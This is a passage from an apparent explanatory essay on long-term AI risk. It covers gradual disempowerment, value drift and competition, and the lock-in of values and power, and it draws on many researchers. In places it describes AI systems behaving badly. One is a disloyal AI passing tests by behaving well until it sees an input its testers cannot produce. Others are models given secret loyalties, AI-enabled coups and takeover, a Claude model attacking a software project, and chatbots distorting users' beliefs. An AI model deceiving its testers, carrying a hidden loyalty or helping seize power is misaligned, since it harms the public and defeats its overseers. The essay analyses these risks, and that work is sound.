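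How people would fare is less certain. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even their basic needs. The first can lead to the second. If the economy grew a thousandfold while the human share of income fell from 100% to 1%, people would have ten times as much money. But if the price of land rose as fast as the economy, they could afford only a hundredth as much land. Food and housing could become unaffordable even if manufactured goods were almost free.

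In the extreme case, an AI economy would outbid people for the land, energy and water they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues consider extinction a plausible result, because supporting a flourishing human population takes a substantial share of the world's resources. Extinction is the least certain part of their argument, since even slight concern for people could save them, as it could after a takeover. The loss of bargaining power leads much more directly to political irrelevance, which could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably.

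### Could people prevent it?

Davidson thinks the argument is too quick to treat handing decisions to AI as a loss. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Aligned AI could make better decisions on their behalf and give them more effective control, so refusing to hand decisions over might be a grave mistake. He also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerged. A sudden takeover or an AI-assisted coup, by contrast, might leave no time to respond.

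Good advice would help people who didn't realise they were losing influence. It would help less where everyone understood the problem but anyone who acted alone would lose out. For example, every company's AI could correctly advise it to replace its staff to avoid bankruptcy, even though these decisions would together leave the public with very little power.

AI could also represent people in negotiations and make large agreements much easier to reach. This may be the best answer to Kulveit and colleagues, since failures of coordination are central to their argument. But however well AI negotiates, people still need something to offer, so they would have to secure such agreements while their work and votes still mattered, and find ways to enforce them afterwards.

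Other critics expect the owners of AI to stay in charge. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter thought the same forces were more likely to concentrate power in a few people, or in plainly misaligned AIs, than to disempower everyone. Control by AI's owners would be little comfort to most people, given how unequal ownership is. The World Inequality Report estimated in 2022 that the poorest half of the world's adults owned about 2% of its wealth. Whether any humans stay in control still matters for the long run, because a future under a few powerful people could differ greatly from one that no human controlled.

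Owners of capital might not keep control for long either. Kulveit and colleagues discuss an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital would not prevent disempowerment. Someone whose AI made every investment would have little idea what it was doing or whether to believe its reports. England's landed aristocrats had enormous wealth and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but much of the new wealth went to other people, though many aristocrats stayed rich for generations. Rulers also sometimes fight to keep power, as Charles I did in the civil war that led to his execution.

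Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, centres on how likely people are to fight back. It argues that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts both omit the social mechanisms by which people respond to new technology. The accounts include feedback that makes matters worse, but neglect feedback that could slow or reverse the process. People decide what a technology means for them, form movements and sometimes revolt. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled workers now at risk may be better at organising than earlier ones were.

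Countries would also respond differently. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's labour protections might soften the shock, while China's Communist Party could control deployment more tightly. He uses "social singularity" to mean a social upheaval large enough to redirect AI's development, caused by the expectation that transformative AI will arrive. If many people believed a forecast of disempowerment, their reaction could therefore help prevent it.

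Jedlička is right that a smooth slide with almost no opposition is unlikely. But the Luddites lost, and the screenwriters had leverage because the studios still needed writers. Resistance depends on having both a grievance and some bargaining power, and automation increases one while reducing the other. As a crude model, let a be the share of work that AI does, and let the strength of resistance be

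a × (1 − a)

This gives a resistance of 0.09 when AI does 10% of the work, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.09 again at 90%. Resistance peaks at the halfway point and has faded by the time people have the most to complain about. The real peak could come much later if a few hard-to-replace workers, such as electricians at data centres, could still shut everything down.

Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that crushing a revolt might strengthen the existing order. His critique therefore suggests that the course of events is less predictable, but doesn't show that the outcome would be better. It also implies that the timing of resistance is very important, because a movement might win lasting rights to income and political control halfway through automation but fail if it came 20 years later.

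### What the early measurements show

Nobody has a good measure of gradual disempowerment yet, and existing statistics cover only parts of the process. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even for military AI alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. The paper also warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they had already given up their authority.

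The most obvious measure to check is the share of income that goes to workers, which the argument predicts will fall. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, it was 53.8% in the non-farm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. But the share had been falling since about 2000, and most of the drop came before anyone used chatbots at work. Economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the growth of dominant companies, among other things. Wages can also rise while the share falls, if profits rise faster.

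Employment data from 2025 are mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of Danish workers with official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Both studies cover a period before AI agents could do days of skilled work, so they provide little evidence about how such agents will affect jobs.

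There is also some evidence about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, push them into value judgements that weren't their own, or lead them to act against their values. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rate rose over time. Users tended to rate such conversations more highly. This fits Christiano's worry about measurable goals quite well, because a company that trained AI to win approval could end up weakening its users' judgement.

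However, a person can take bad advice from a chatbot and still have a job and a vote that counts. Sharma and colleagues treat the disempowerment Kulveit describes as more permanent, structural and pervasive. They also expect workers to compete with teams of people and AI before competing with AI alone. Early losses of human influence could therefore look like ordinary competition, in which some people do better than others.

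Political trends are even harder to interpret. The V-Dem Institute, which tracks democracy worldwide, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in more than 20 years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. Democracy had been declining for years before AI could have had much effect on it, so the count is not evidence that AI has made voters less powerful.

All these figures describe what happens while people cooperate, but people's leverage depends on what would happen if they stopped. Researchers could study that more directly by comparing how much output companies lose in strikes before and after they automate, or by asking which public services could continue if officials refused to work. If a dock strike that once closed a port now barely delays a ship, the dockworkers have lost power, even if their wages have risen.

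## Value drift and competition as the default course of history

People could keep full control of their machines and still end up with a future that nobody alive today would want, because the people in control would have changed. Value drift is change in what agents or societies care about that nobody chose. The economist Robin Hanson thinks there has always been a great deal of it and that there will soon be much more, with or without misaligned AI. His argument goes roughly like this:

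1. Human values are very flexible. Anthropologists have found societies with sharply different views of family, work, religion and war.
2. Over the past 100,000 years values have changed greatly, at about the same pace as technology and the economy.
3. Growth will probably speed up a lot, perhaps more than fiftyfold within a century or so.
4. Values will then change much faster too, so our descendants will soon care about very different things, even if nobody builds AI.
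5. If this happens fast enough, people alive today will share the world with descendants who are more powerful than they are and don't share their values.
6. That is most of what people fear from misaligned AI, so fear of AI is mostly fear of the future.

The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases debates in which Hanson gives the history behind the third step. The economy took about 250,000 years to double in the age of foragers, about 1,000 years after that until a few centuries ago, and takes about 15 years now. Another fiftyfold jump would mean doubling every three or four months, so 20 years would bring as much change as 1,000 years at today's rate. The two earlier jumps were larger than fiftyfold, but two cases are very little evidence for predicting a third.

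Values can change within a lifetime. The share of American adults who told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. Most people today would call that progress, so a large change in values is not necessarily a loss.

The last step is the most doubtful. Hanson accepts that a sudden AI takeover would be faster than ordinary change, and that a single AI in control would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans. In a slower transition, older people might retire and live off their investments, though he doesn't think this is guaranteed. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he doubted that AI would destroy much more of the future's value than other scenarios would.

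Hanson also thinks people should regard AIs as their descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he argues that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals living alongside them but indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. He defines a descendant as anything that inherits features from earlier things and can pass them on, and AIs inherit an enormous amount of human culture. The definition is coherent, but Hanson acknowledges that it can also include a novel or a computer virus. It doesn't explain why parents who love their children should feel the same way about AIs.

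### Cultural drift

More recently, Hanson has argued that something has gone wrong with human culture. Cultures evolve by a kind of natural selection, in which groups with harmful habits shrink and others copy the groups that do well. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* traces his worry to the biological claim that selection between species matters more than selection within them. Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures, so the number of separate cultures matters.

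In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson compares keeping a culture adaptive to keeping a car on a winding road. The car stays on the road if the driver goes slowly, sees clearly and can steer in time. Whether a culture stays adaptive depends on four conditions, and he thinks all of them have worsened since about 1700.

| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands, mostly peasant communities of about a thousand people | One or two hundred nations, with elites who largely share one culture |
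| Pressure on harmful habits | War, famine and disease could finish off a weakened community | Wealth, peace and medicine keep nearly every culture alive |
| Change in circumstances | The economy doubled in about 1,000 years | It doubles in less than 20 |
| Change from within | Slow, because most people tried to live as their parents had | Fast, because people admire activists who overturn old norms |

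According to Hanson's *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, the problem lies with norms and marks of status that a whole society has to share, because people can't try out different ones as easily as they can songs or technologies. For example, Iran is the only country that allows people to sell a kidney. If that is a good policy, the rest of the world has just one example to learn from, and if every country had the same bad policy, there would be no example to show them their mistake.

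Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates. He sees roughly half a dozen cultural trends that lead people to have fewer children, and expects a shrinking population to stop innovation. He estimates that, unless AI takes over the research, the world will make a bit more than half a century's worth of progress, measured at past rates, before innovation stops.

Mistakes do seem to last longer when there are fewer cultures and weaker selection. It is harder to show that modern culture is a mistake. People in rich countries live longer and more comfortably than peasants did in 1700, and many others risk their lives to join them. Hanson would reply that a culture can be pleasant and still fail to last, which is what he means by maladaptive. But low fertility is only one symptom, and contraception, longer schooling and expensive housing may explain much of it without any general breakdown of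 cultural evolution.

A culture can also spread without being good. Selection was strong in 1700, and it left serfdom and slavery in place across much of the world. Hanson's proposed remedy for drift depends on restoring strong selection. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he becomes more hopeful about drift, provided that human-level AI or computer emulations of human brains arrive before civilisation declines. People resist letting capitalism run more of their own lives, but they might let it run the lives of AIs, and competition among AIs could then provide that selection. He worries that people might prevent this by loving AIs too much and protecting them from markets, as they protect one another, or by hating them too much. Anyone who fears what competition does to values would consider this remedy worse than the drift.

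### A future nobody chose

Strong selection has already led humanity to outcomes few people would have chosen. Farming produces more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers could support larger populations and usually won fights with foragers over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Guive Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody made the decision.

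Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could be good or bad. The term doesn't cover competition that people set up on purpose, as when voters want politicians to compete for their support.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel concludes more generally that no generation really gets to choose the future while competition is strong or values drift at random. Nobody decided that complex states, stricter hierarchies and widespread slavery should follow farming, and nobody chose the modern world either. If humanity has never controlled its future, it's unclear what people mean when they worry that AI will make humanity lose control of it.

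Garfinkel suggests some clearer versions of the worry. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually unhappy with their world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and take control for the first time. All of these could happen even if AI does what its users intend. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear energy, failed for political rather than technical reasons.

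In the discussion of his post, one reply proposed that misaligned AI threatens humanity's *potential* to control its future, which people can lose even if they have never used it. Another suggested that AI will take control one way or another, so this could be people's only chance to control the future. If either reply is right, the usual way of talking about AI risk still makes sense. The replies also make the default course matter more, because people could avoid an AI takeover and still miss their chance. Garfinkel notes, though, that missing it is bad only if the people who took control would have chosen something better than what happened by default.

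Values may not be the main thing to control. Garfinkel thinks new technology changed how people lived and many of their values changed afterwards, rather than foragers first becoming keener on slavery and hierarchy and then taking up farming. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed from the average society of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. So a generation that passed on its values perfectly might still have little control over the world its descendants lived in.

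### Selection for growth

Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* describes how competition could eliminate nearly everything people value without any violence. Biological evolution is slow because human generations take decades, but digital minds could copy themselves as fast as they could pay for hardware. Copies of a mind that spent all its income on copying itself would soon outnumber copies of one that spent some of it on music or friendship. Eventually almost every mind would only work and copy itself, even if no mind had ever changed what it cared about.

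Bostrom argues that evolution might not preserve art and humour. They may have evolved partly, like a peacock's tail, to show off health and intelligence. Digital minds might be able to prove their abilities with fewer resources, such as by letting an auditor inspect them, and the displays would then be wasteful. In one of his scenarios, minds do nothing but work. In another, they replace more and more of their own parts with efficient specialised modules, until the economy is highly advanced but nobody is conscious to enjoy it. Assadi compares this kind of loss to the ancestors of whales losing their feet.

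A very small difference in growth is enough. Suppose two groups start out equal. One puts everything it can into growth and grows by 2.0% a year. The other spends a twentieth of its growth budget on things it enjoys, and grows by 1.9%. After t years, the slower group's share of the total is

1 ÷ (1 + (1.02 ÷ 1.019)^t)

The slower group's share falls to 27% after 1,000 years, 12% after 2,000 and 0.7% after 5,000. If populations of digital minds grew by the same percentages every day instead of every year, the slower group's share would fall to 0.7% in less than 14 years.

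The slower group still grows even as its share falls. But nothing physical could grow by 2% a year for 5,000 years, because it would end up about 10⁴³ times its original size. Once energy or matter runs short, the groups compete for a fixed total, and the same small disadvantage makes the slower group shrink.

The example assumes that neither group's values ever change. Suppose each year one in 2,000 members of the fast group takes up some other interest and joins the slow group. The slow group then levels off at about half the total instead of disappearing. Human values change more easily than that, which may be part of why the pursuit of growth hasn't already driven out everything else. So value drift can protect some of what selection would remove. Digital minds that copied themselves exactly would not have this protection.

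Present conditions may also make competition look weaker than it will be in the long run. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, with little visible disadvantage. Assadi gives two reasons why such freedom might not last. First, people today are far richer than they need to be to survive, but if growth stops and population catches up, they will have less to spare. Second, technology now changes so fast that no way of life has time to win out before the conditions that favoured it disappear. If technology stopped improving, those conditions would last long enough for the ways of life they favour to win out.

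### What could stop the process

A singleton could end the competition by making it unprofitable to put growth above everything else. In the example, a 5% tax on what the fast group invests would cut its growth to 1.9%, and the slower group would keep its half. Bostrom argued that in some circumstances a globally coordinated policy of this kind would be the only remedy.

Independent powers could get the same result from an agreement, if they could check that everyone kept to it and punish anyone who didn't. They would have to catch even small cheats, because a group with a thousandth of the total and the same 0.1-point advantage in growth would overtake everyone else combined in about 7,000 years. Assadi adds that strong defences might make agreement unnecessary, because a community that nobody could conquer could ignore how fast its rivals grew.

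Groups could also all put growth first without any agreement, and pursue their own values later. If the music lovers saved everything for 5,000 years, they would still have half the total and could spend it all on music. A group that wants only growth gains no advantage if every other group also puts growth first in the meantime. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman made a similar argument about settling space. The plan works only if the competition eventually ends and the music lovers still love music when it does. It would also be bad for everyone who lived during the wait.

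Assadi uses his three safeguards, world government, strong coordination and strong defences, to put a lower limit on the chance of an evolutionary future. If there is a 50% chance of a world government, a 50% chance of strong coordination without one, and a 50% chance of strong enough defences without either, the chance of having none of the three is 12.5%. To get that chance below 1%, someone would need to be about 78% confident in each safeguard, given that the earlier ones had failed.

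The growth-first strategy gives some reason to doubt the calculation's assumption that competition always wins without these safeguards. On the other hand, having a safeguard doesn't mean anyone will use it well. Assadi leaves open how bad an evolutionary future would be, and warns that trying to prevent it might be hopeless or increase other risks.

### Carlsmith's reply to Hanson

Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it as a hostile outsider merely because it is different. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, replies that some differences are good reasons for fear. If Bob likes murdering people and is about to gain power, his neighbours aren't intolerant for trying to stop him. So it matters whether AIs are more likely than human heirs to kill people, overthrow governments or seize property.

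Hanson thinks they aren't, because companies will design AIs to fit into human jobs, and laws and incentives will restrain AIs as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument. An AI can be good at a human job without having human values. One small example is the Claude model that attacked a real software project while often describing such attacks as harmful. Laws also protect people only while someone can enforce them, which may no longer be true if AIs have most of the military and police power.

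A comment on Carlsmith's essay gives a better argument for Hanson's side. Intelligent people could perhaps band together and rob everyone else, but they don't, partly because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as one group. AIs might be just as divided. An AI planning a coup would have to tell others about it, and any of them might report it. Such divisions would make a coordinated takeover less likely, but they would not help people much if the AIs were all competing for the same land and energy and none needed humans.

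Hanson also asks how sure anyone can be that human descendants would behave better than AI if their values changed as much in a decade as they would in 1,000 years at today's rate. Conquest and slavery show that humans do not always treat each other mercifully. Still, younger generations usually grow up with older ones, depend on them for years and inherit from them. An AI might have none of those ties, so the case for fearing AI more than human descendants seems fairly strong when it comes to violence and rights.

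Carlsmith then supposes that Hanson is right about drift, and that human descendants left to themselves would create a world worth nothing by our standards. That would be no reason to relax about AI, because people who want the future to be valuable would have to guard against human drift as well as misaligned AI. This practical conclusion is nearly the opposite of the one Hanson draws from the same premises.

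Hanson objects that controlling our descendants' values is unfair to them, and says we should be glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix ours. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, and even beings who wanted to create as much suffering as possible would be. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad if they fully understood what happened. Perhaps Aristotle could have been persuaded that slavery is wrong, in which case preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson says that reasoning had little to do with how values changed. If the Greeks would still be horrified after careful thought, their example is hardly a reason to let values change that way again.

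People could guard against value drift without preserving today's opinions, by allowing any change they would endorse on reflection. Influencing which people come to exist is also different from brainwashing people who already exist, though Carlsmith thinks training AI raises more serious worries of that kind. He remains uncomfortable with trying to control future people's values, and with good reason, since anyone with the power to prevent bad changes could also prevent good ones.

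### What would decide the matter

Whether AI or ordinary drift is the greater danger depends mostly on how far human values would move from anything people today would accept on reflection, and on how similar those values are to the ones AIs are likely to have. Suppose the future that people alive today would choose after long reflection is worth 100.

| Worth of a future under human heirs | Worth of a future under AIs | Lost to human drift | Further loss if AIs take over |
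|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| 90 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| 20 | 60 | 80 | −40, a gain |

If the chance of a takeover is 20%, then in the first case preventing a takeover is worth 17 points and preventing drift in the other 80% of futures is worth 8. In the third case, preventing a takeover is worth nothing in the long run and preventing drift is worth 76. In every case, the deaths of people alive today would be another reason to prevent a violent takeover.

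In the debates that Lantz paraphrases, Grace thinks that what people want as a means to something else changes a lot, while core values such as happiness change much less. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most ancient people would approve of the modern world after the initial shock. He would even be mostly fine with a galaxy run according to the values of China in 2000 BC. Hanson replies that many ancients would have hated changes such as neglect of their gods, disrespect for elders and putting romance before family duty.

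People who disagree about how much value drift will destroy may be describing the same history at different levels of detail. In Hanson's example, someone who likes a particular song might not mind losing it if hip hop survived, losing hip hop if music survived, or even losing music if people had something equally complex and expressive. Hanson can find no principle for deciding where to stop. Someone who wants hip hop to survive will expect to lose nearly everything to drift, while someone who only wants skilful expression of some kind may expect to lose very little.

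There is some evidence that human values overlap at a fairly general level. In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives, returning favours and dividing resources fairly. People almost always considered these behaviours good. But people can agree that fairness is good and still disagree about whether it applies to slaves, foreigners or animals, so this is only weak evidence that they would agree after reflection. The records also cover only biological humans, and descendants who had redesigned their own minds might have much less in common with them.

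Nobody has comparable evidence about the values of AIs that are free to do as they like. Present systems learn from human writing, which makes overlap with human values more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If human value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, drift among human heirs could ruin it too, so the last row of the table is possible. An AI that had absorbed today's values and kept them could create a future closer to what people now want than their descendants would after a few thousand years of drift.

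## How values and power could become locked in

Values have always changed over time, partly because nobody could prevent it. Rulers died, children disagreed with their parents, and officials ignored old rules. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove these obstacles to preserving values. An institution run by AGI could then pursue almost any set of values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

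They use "lock-in" to mean a sharp drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, so human extinction counts too. They worry especially about global value lock-in, after which everyone with power holds values from a much narrower range than was possible before and is very unlikely ever to adopt others. It need not be permanent, but it must last at least millions of years and make a substantial difference to the future's value.

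Ord described lock-in as a point when key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. This definition fits people who can't overthrow a tyrant, but it doesn't fit the tyrant, who is able to change things but never will. To avoid this problem, Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by how likely change is, rather than by who could make it. They acknowledge the drawback that both a rash decision and the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries can count as lock-in.

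"AGI and Lock-In" argues that lock-in is feasible, but does not claim that anyone will choose it. To lock in values, someone would have to preserve a statement of them, build AI institutions that pursue them faithfully, and protect those institutions from disruption.

### Preserving the values

Writing preserves people's words but not their judgement. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about embryo research. With AGI, the founders of an institution could spend years explaining their constitution to an AI, discuss hundreds of strange cases with it, and store the AI along with the text. If scientists learn to emulate human brains on computers, the founders could store emulations of their own brains.

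Extra copies would protect all this from decay. Suppose an institution keeps five copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupted in any year, independently of the others. Every year it compares them and replaces any copy that disagrees with the majority. The values are lost only if at least three copies go wrong in the same year. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the yearly chance of this is about

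10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁷

That is one failure in 10¹⁷ years, or about seven million times the age of the universe. A single copy would last a million years on average.

However, the five copies may not fail independently. A bug in the software that compares them could corrupt all five, as could a flaw in a chip used at every site. Even a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of such a shared fault cuts the expected lifetime from 10¹⁷ years to a billion. A deliberate attack is worse still, because an enemy who knows that three copies make a majority will target three. Keeping seven copies instead of five would make losing a majority to independent failures nearly 300,000 times rarer, but it might not protect against shared faults or deliberate attacks.

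Finnveden and colleagues assume that faults in different copies of the stored values are independent only when they are small hardware faults. For anything larger, they rely on spreading copies around the world, so that only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. Storing the values is therefore relatively easy, and whether they last depends mostly on security and politics.

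### Building institutions that stay faithful

Even an AI with perfectly preserved values could come to care about different things as it acts in a changing world and learns about it. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and intuitions that experience keeps altering. If AI values are similar, a system that spent a century running power grids might end up with slightly different goals. Error correction wouldn't catch this, because the computer would have carried out every step correctly.

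The main remedy is for the institution to consult a fresh copy of the founders' original AI whenever a difficult or important question arises, while experienced systems do the daily work. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of interpreting what they wrote.

The fresh copy would need a briefing, and whoever wrote it could influence the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose starting many copies, giving them the facts and arguments in different orders, and having them compare their conclusions. Copies that knew less could also question copies that knew more, to check whether the better-informed ones had come to want something the original would have rejected outright.

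Sometimes an institution's original values won't settle a new question. Suppose a constitution guarantees one vote per person, and then people learn to make a million digital copies of themselves. The founders may never have considered whether each copy should vote. A cautious institution could pick a tolerable answer and avoid the subject from then on. It could even ban philosophy, or halt technology so that fewer new questions arose. Stagnation makes stability much easier, which is why Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years.

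All of this requires AI that has the intended goals, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. But a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than today's companies do. It would need only human-level AI, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it could forbid anyone else to build faster systems. It could also tolerate small errors, such as an AI that enforces a weapons ban misjudging a few borderline cases.

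A disloyal AI could still pass testing by behaving well until it saw an input its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. To guard against this, the institution could supervise its systems closely whenever such an input appeared, and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden and colleagues admit that they can't rule out every source of drift, and they are less sure of this step than of the other two. They also warn that some AIs may deserve moral concern, so constantly resetting and interrogating them could be a serious wrong.

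### Preventing disruption

Past attempts at permanent rule failed quickly. In a 2005 Econlib post about his chapter on "the totalitarian threat", the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or just lucky. Hitler's thousand-year Reich lost a war and lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy after Mao died.

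Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime's long-term survival depends mainly on finding heirs who still believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime has to let those heirs learn from the outside world or fall dangerously far behind, but what they learn may make them stop believing in the regime. A totalitarian world government would avoid this problem because there would be no freer countries, and AI or a cure for ageing could make heirs unnecessary.

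In a later post for Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000, or about 0.5% per century if the risk of one emerging is spread evenly. He made this estimate long before AI could do skilled work, so it may be too low now. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that no totalitarian state has come close to global dominance, but argues that AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons mean one might soon. It rates this danger as less likely than some other global catastrophes.

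Dictators also bring themselves down through bad decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a model in which repression and poor judgement reinforce each other. Repression gives a dictator more to lose if he falls, so he picks subordinates for loyalty rather than competence, and then nobody can talk him out of a disastrous war. AI advisers could be both loyal and competent, which could help him avoid such mistakes if he listened to them.

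A regime that used AI to run its army, police and factories would no longer need its people's cooperation, and it might be able to afford an AI to watch each citizen. According to Finnveden and colleagues, renting computing power equal to a human brain cost around $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching all eight billion people day and night would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the cost would fall to about $20 trillion a year after 20 years.

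The regime might not need to watch people very closely, because it would mainly have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or escaping to somewhere beyond its control.

Natural threats would be a smaller problem. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions endanger humanity mostly by blocking sunlight and killing crops, and an AI civilisation with nuclear power wouldn't need crops. Aliens are the main exception, because they could be stronger than the regime when the two first met. However, Finnveden and colleagues cite models in which that meeting is probably billions of years away. Leaving aliens aside, the researchers think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

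### Other ways to make values last

MacAskill describes several ways values could last, not all of which depend on an AI enforcing a constitution. One is for a ruler to become immortal. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medical advances could have a similar effect by keeping a biological ruler alive indefinitely.

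Even people who die could lock in their values by designing their successors. Most future minds will probably be AIs, whose makers will choose their goals, and parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator who could design loyal subjects would not need secret police. Even without a dictator, a society might give every new mind the moral views of the day. If moral progress depends on young people disagreeing with their elders, it could then stop, and everyone would sincerely approve of the result.

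People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could make himself incapable of doubt, or a party member could prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. Someone who gave himself a desire to obey a teacher, and a desire to keep that desire, would probably never undo the change. Social pressure could spread such modifications well beyond extremists, since anyone who refused to become permanently hostile to a hated view might look suspicious.

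Finally, power could become fixed if defence were much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until new weapons overcame them. If defenders still had the advantage once every important weapon had been invented, each group could keep what it held forever, including any star systems it had claimed by then. The world could contain many different societies with no single ruler, but the early division of territory would largely determine who had power from then on.

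MacAskill expects these and other developments to make the future considerably less open. He estimates that the expected variance in its value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could lock in its power in stages, without starting from a plan for a million years. MacAskill imagines leaders who are very likely to hold power for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

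Suppose the leaders have a 95% chance of keeping power in each period. If the first period lasts 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, ten periods last 10,230 years. The chance of keeping power through all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the leaders also learn from experience, so that their chance of losing power halves from one period to the next, they have about a 90% chance of ruling indefinitely.

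| Periods survived | Years in power | Chance, with a 5% risk in every period | Chance, if the risk halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 70 | 86% | 91% |
| 5 | 310 | 77% | 91% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | About 10.5 million | 36% | 90% |

The regime's chance of lasting this long depends mostly on the lengthening periods. If it faced a 5% risk in every decade instead, its chance of lasting 10,230 years would be effectively zero. No regime has ever kept doubling its security like this, and there may be limits to how far anyone could. But the calculation shows that the point of no return could come while the leaders' grip on power still looks temporary.

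MacAskill thinks that if the United States were to win the race to superintelligence and build AI institutions on its constitutional principles, the people who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 might turn out to have shaped the very long run.

### Who could do it

Soldiers who refuse orders can stop a coup, as elite Soviet troops did in Moscow in August 1991. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could make such refusals irrelevant. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. An executive at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which they might pass on to the models they helped build. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

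Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing it for secret loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to the most powerful systems. These measures seem most useful before a coup, because the winners would have a strong incentive to abolish them.

A whole country could also become dominant. If AI speeds up research enormously, a lead of a few months could become an overwhelming military advantage. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to end up far more powerful than the rest, even if no small group seizes control. The dominant power might be a democracy, and its voters might want to make their own values permanent.

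Rivals that couldn't defeat each other could lock in a treaty. At present a government can break its promises, and so can later governments. With good enough tools for inspecting AI, two countries could build AI military and police systems designed to obey the treaty rather than either government, and each could check the other's. This might prevent a terrible war, but it would also bind people born after the countries signed.

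A misaligned AI that took over would have most of the same advantages, since it wouldn't age and could store copies of itself all over the world. But it would have its own alignment problem, because its values might drift too unless it could make sure that improved versions shared its goals.

Solving alignment would make lock-in by people easier, because a ruler could then build AI that served him faithfully. Suppose, for illustration, that a misaligned AI locks in bad values whenever alignment fails, and that people lock in bad values in 20% of the cases where it succeeds. If the chance of solving alignment is 50%, AI causes a bad lock-in in 50% of futures and people cause one in 10%. Raising the chance of success to 90% cuts bad lock-in by AI to 10% of futures but raises bad lock-in by people to 18%. The total falls from 60% to 28%, so the alignment work is well worth doing. But people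 now cause nearly two-thirds of the remaining risk, and better alignment would not reduce their part of it.

### Reasons for doubt

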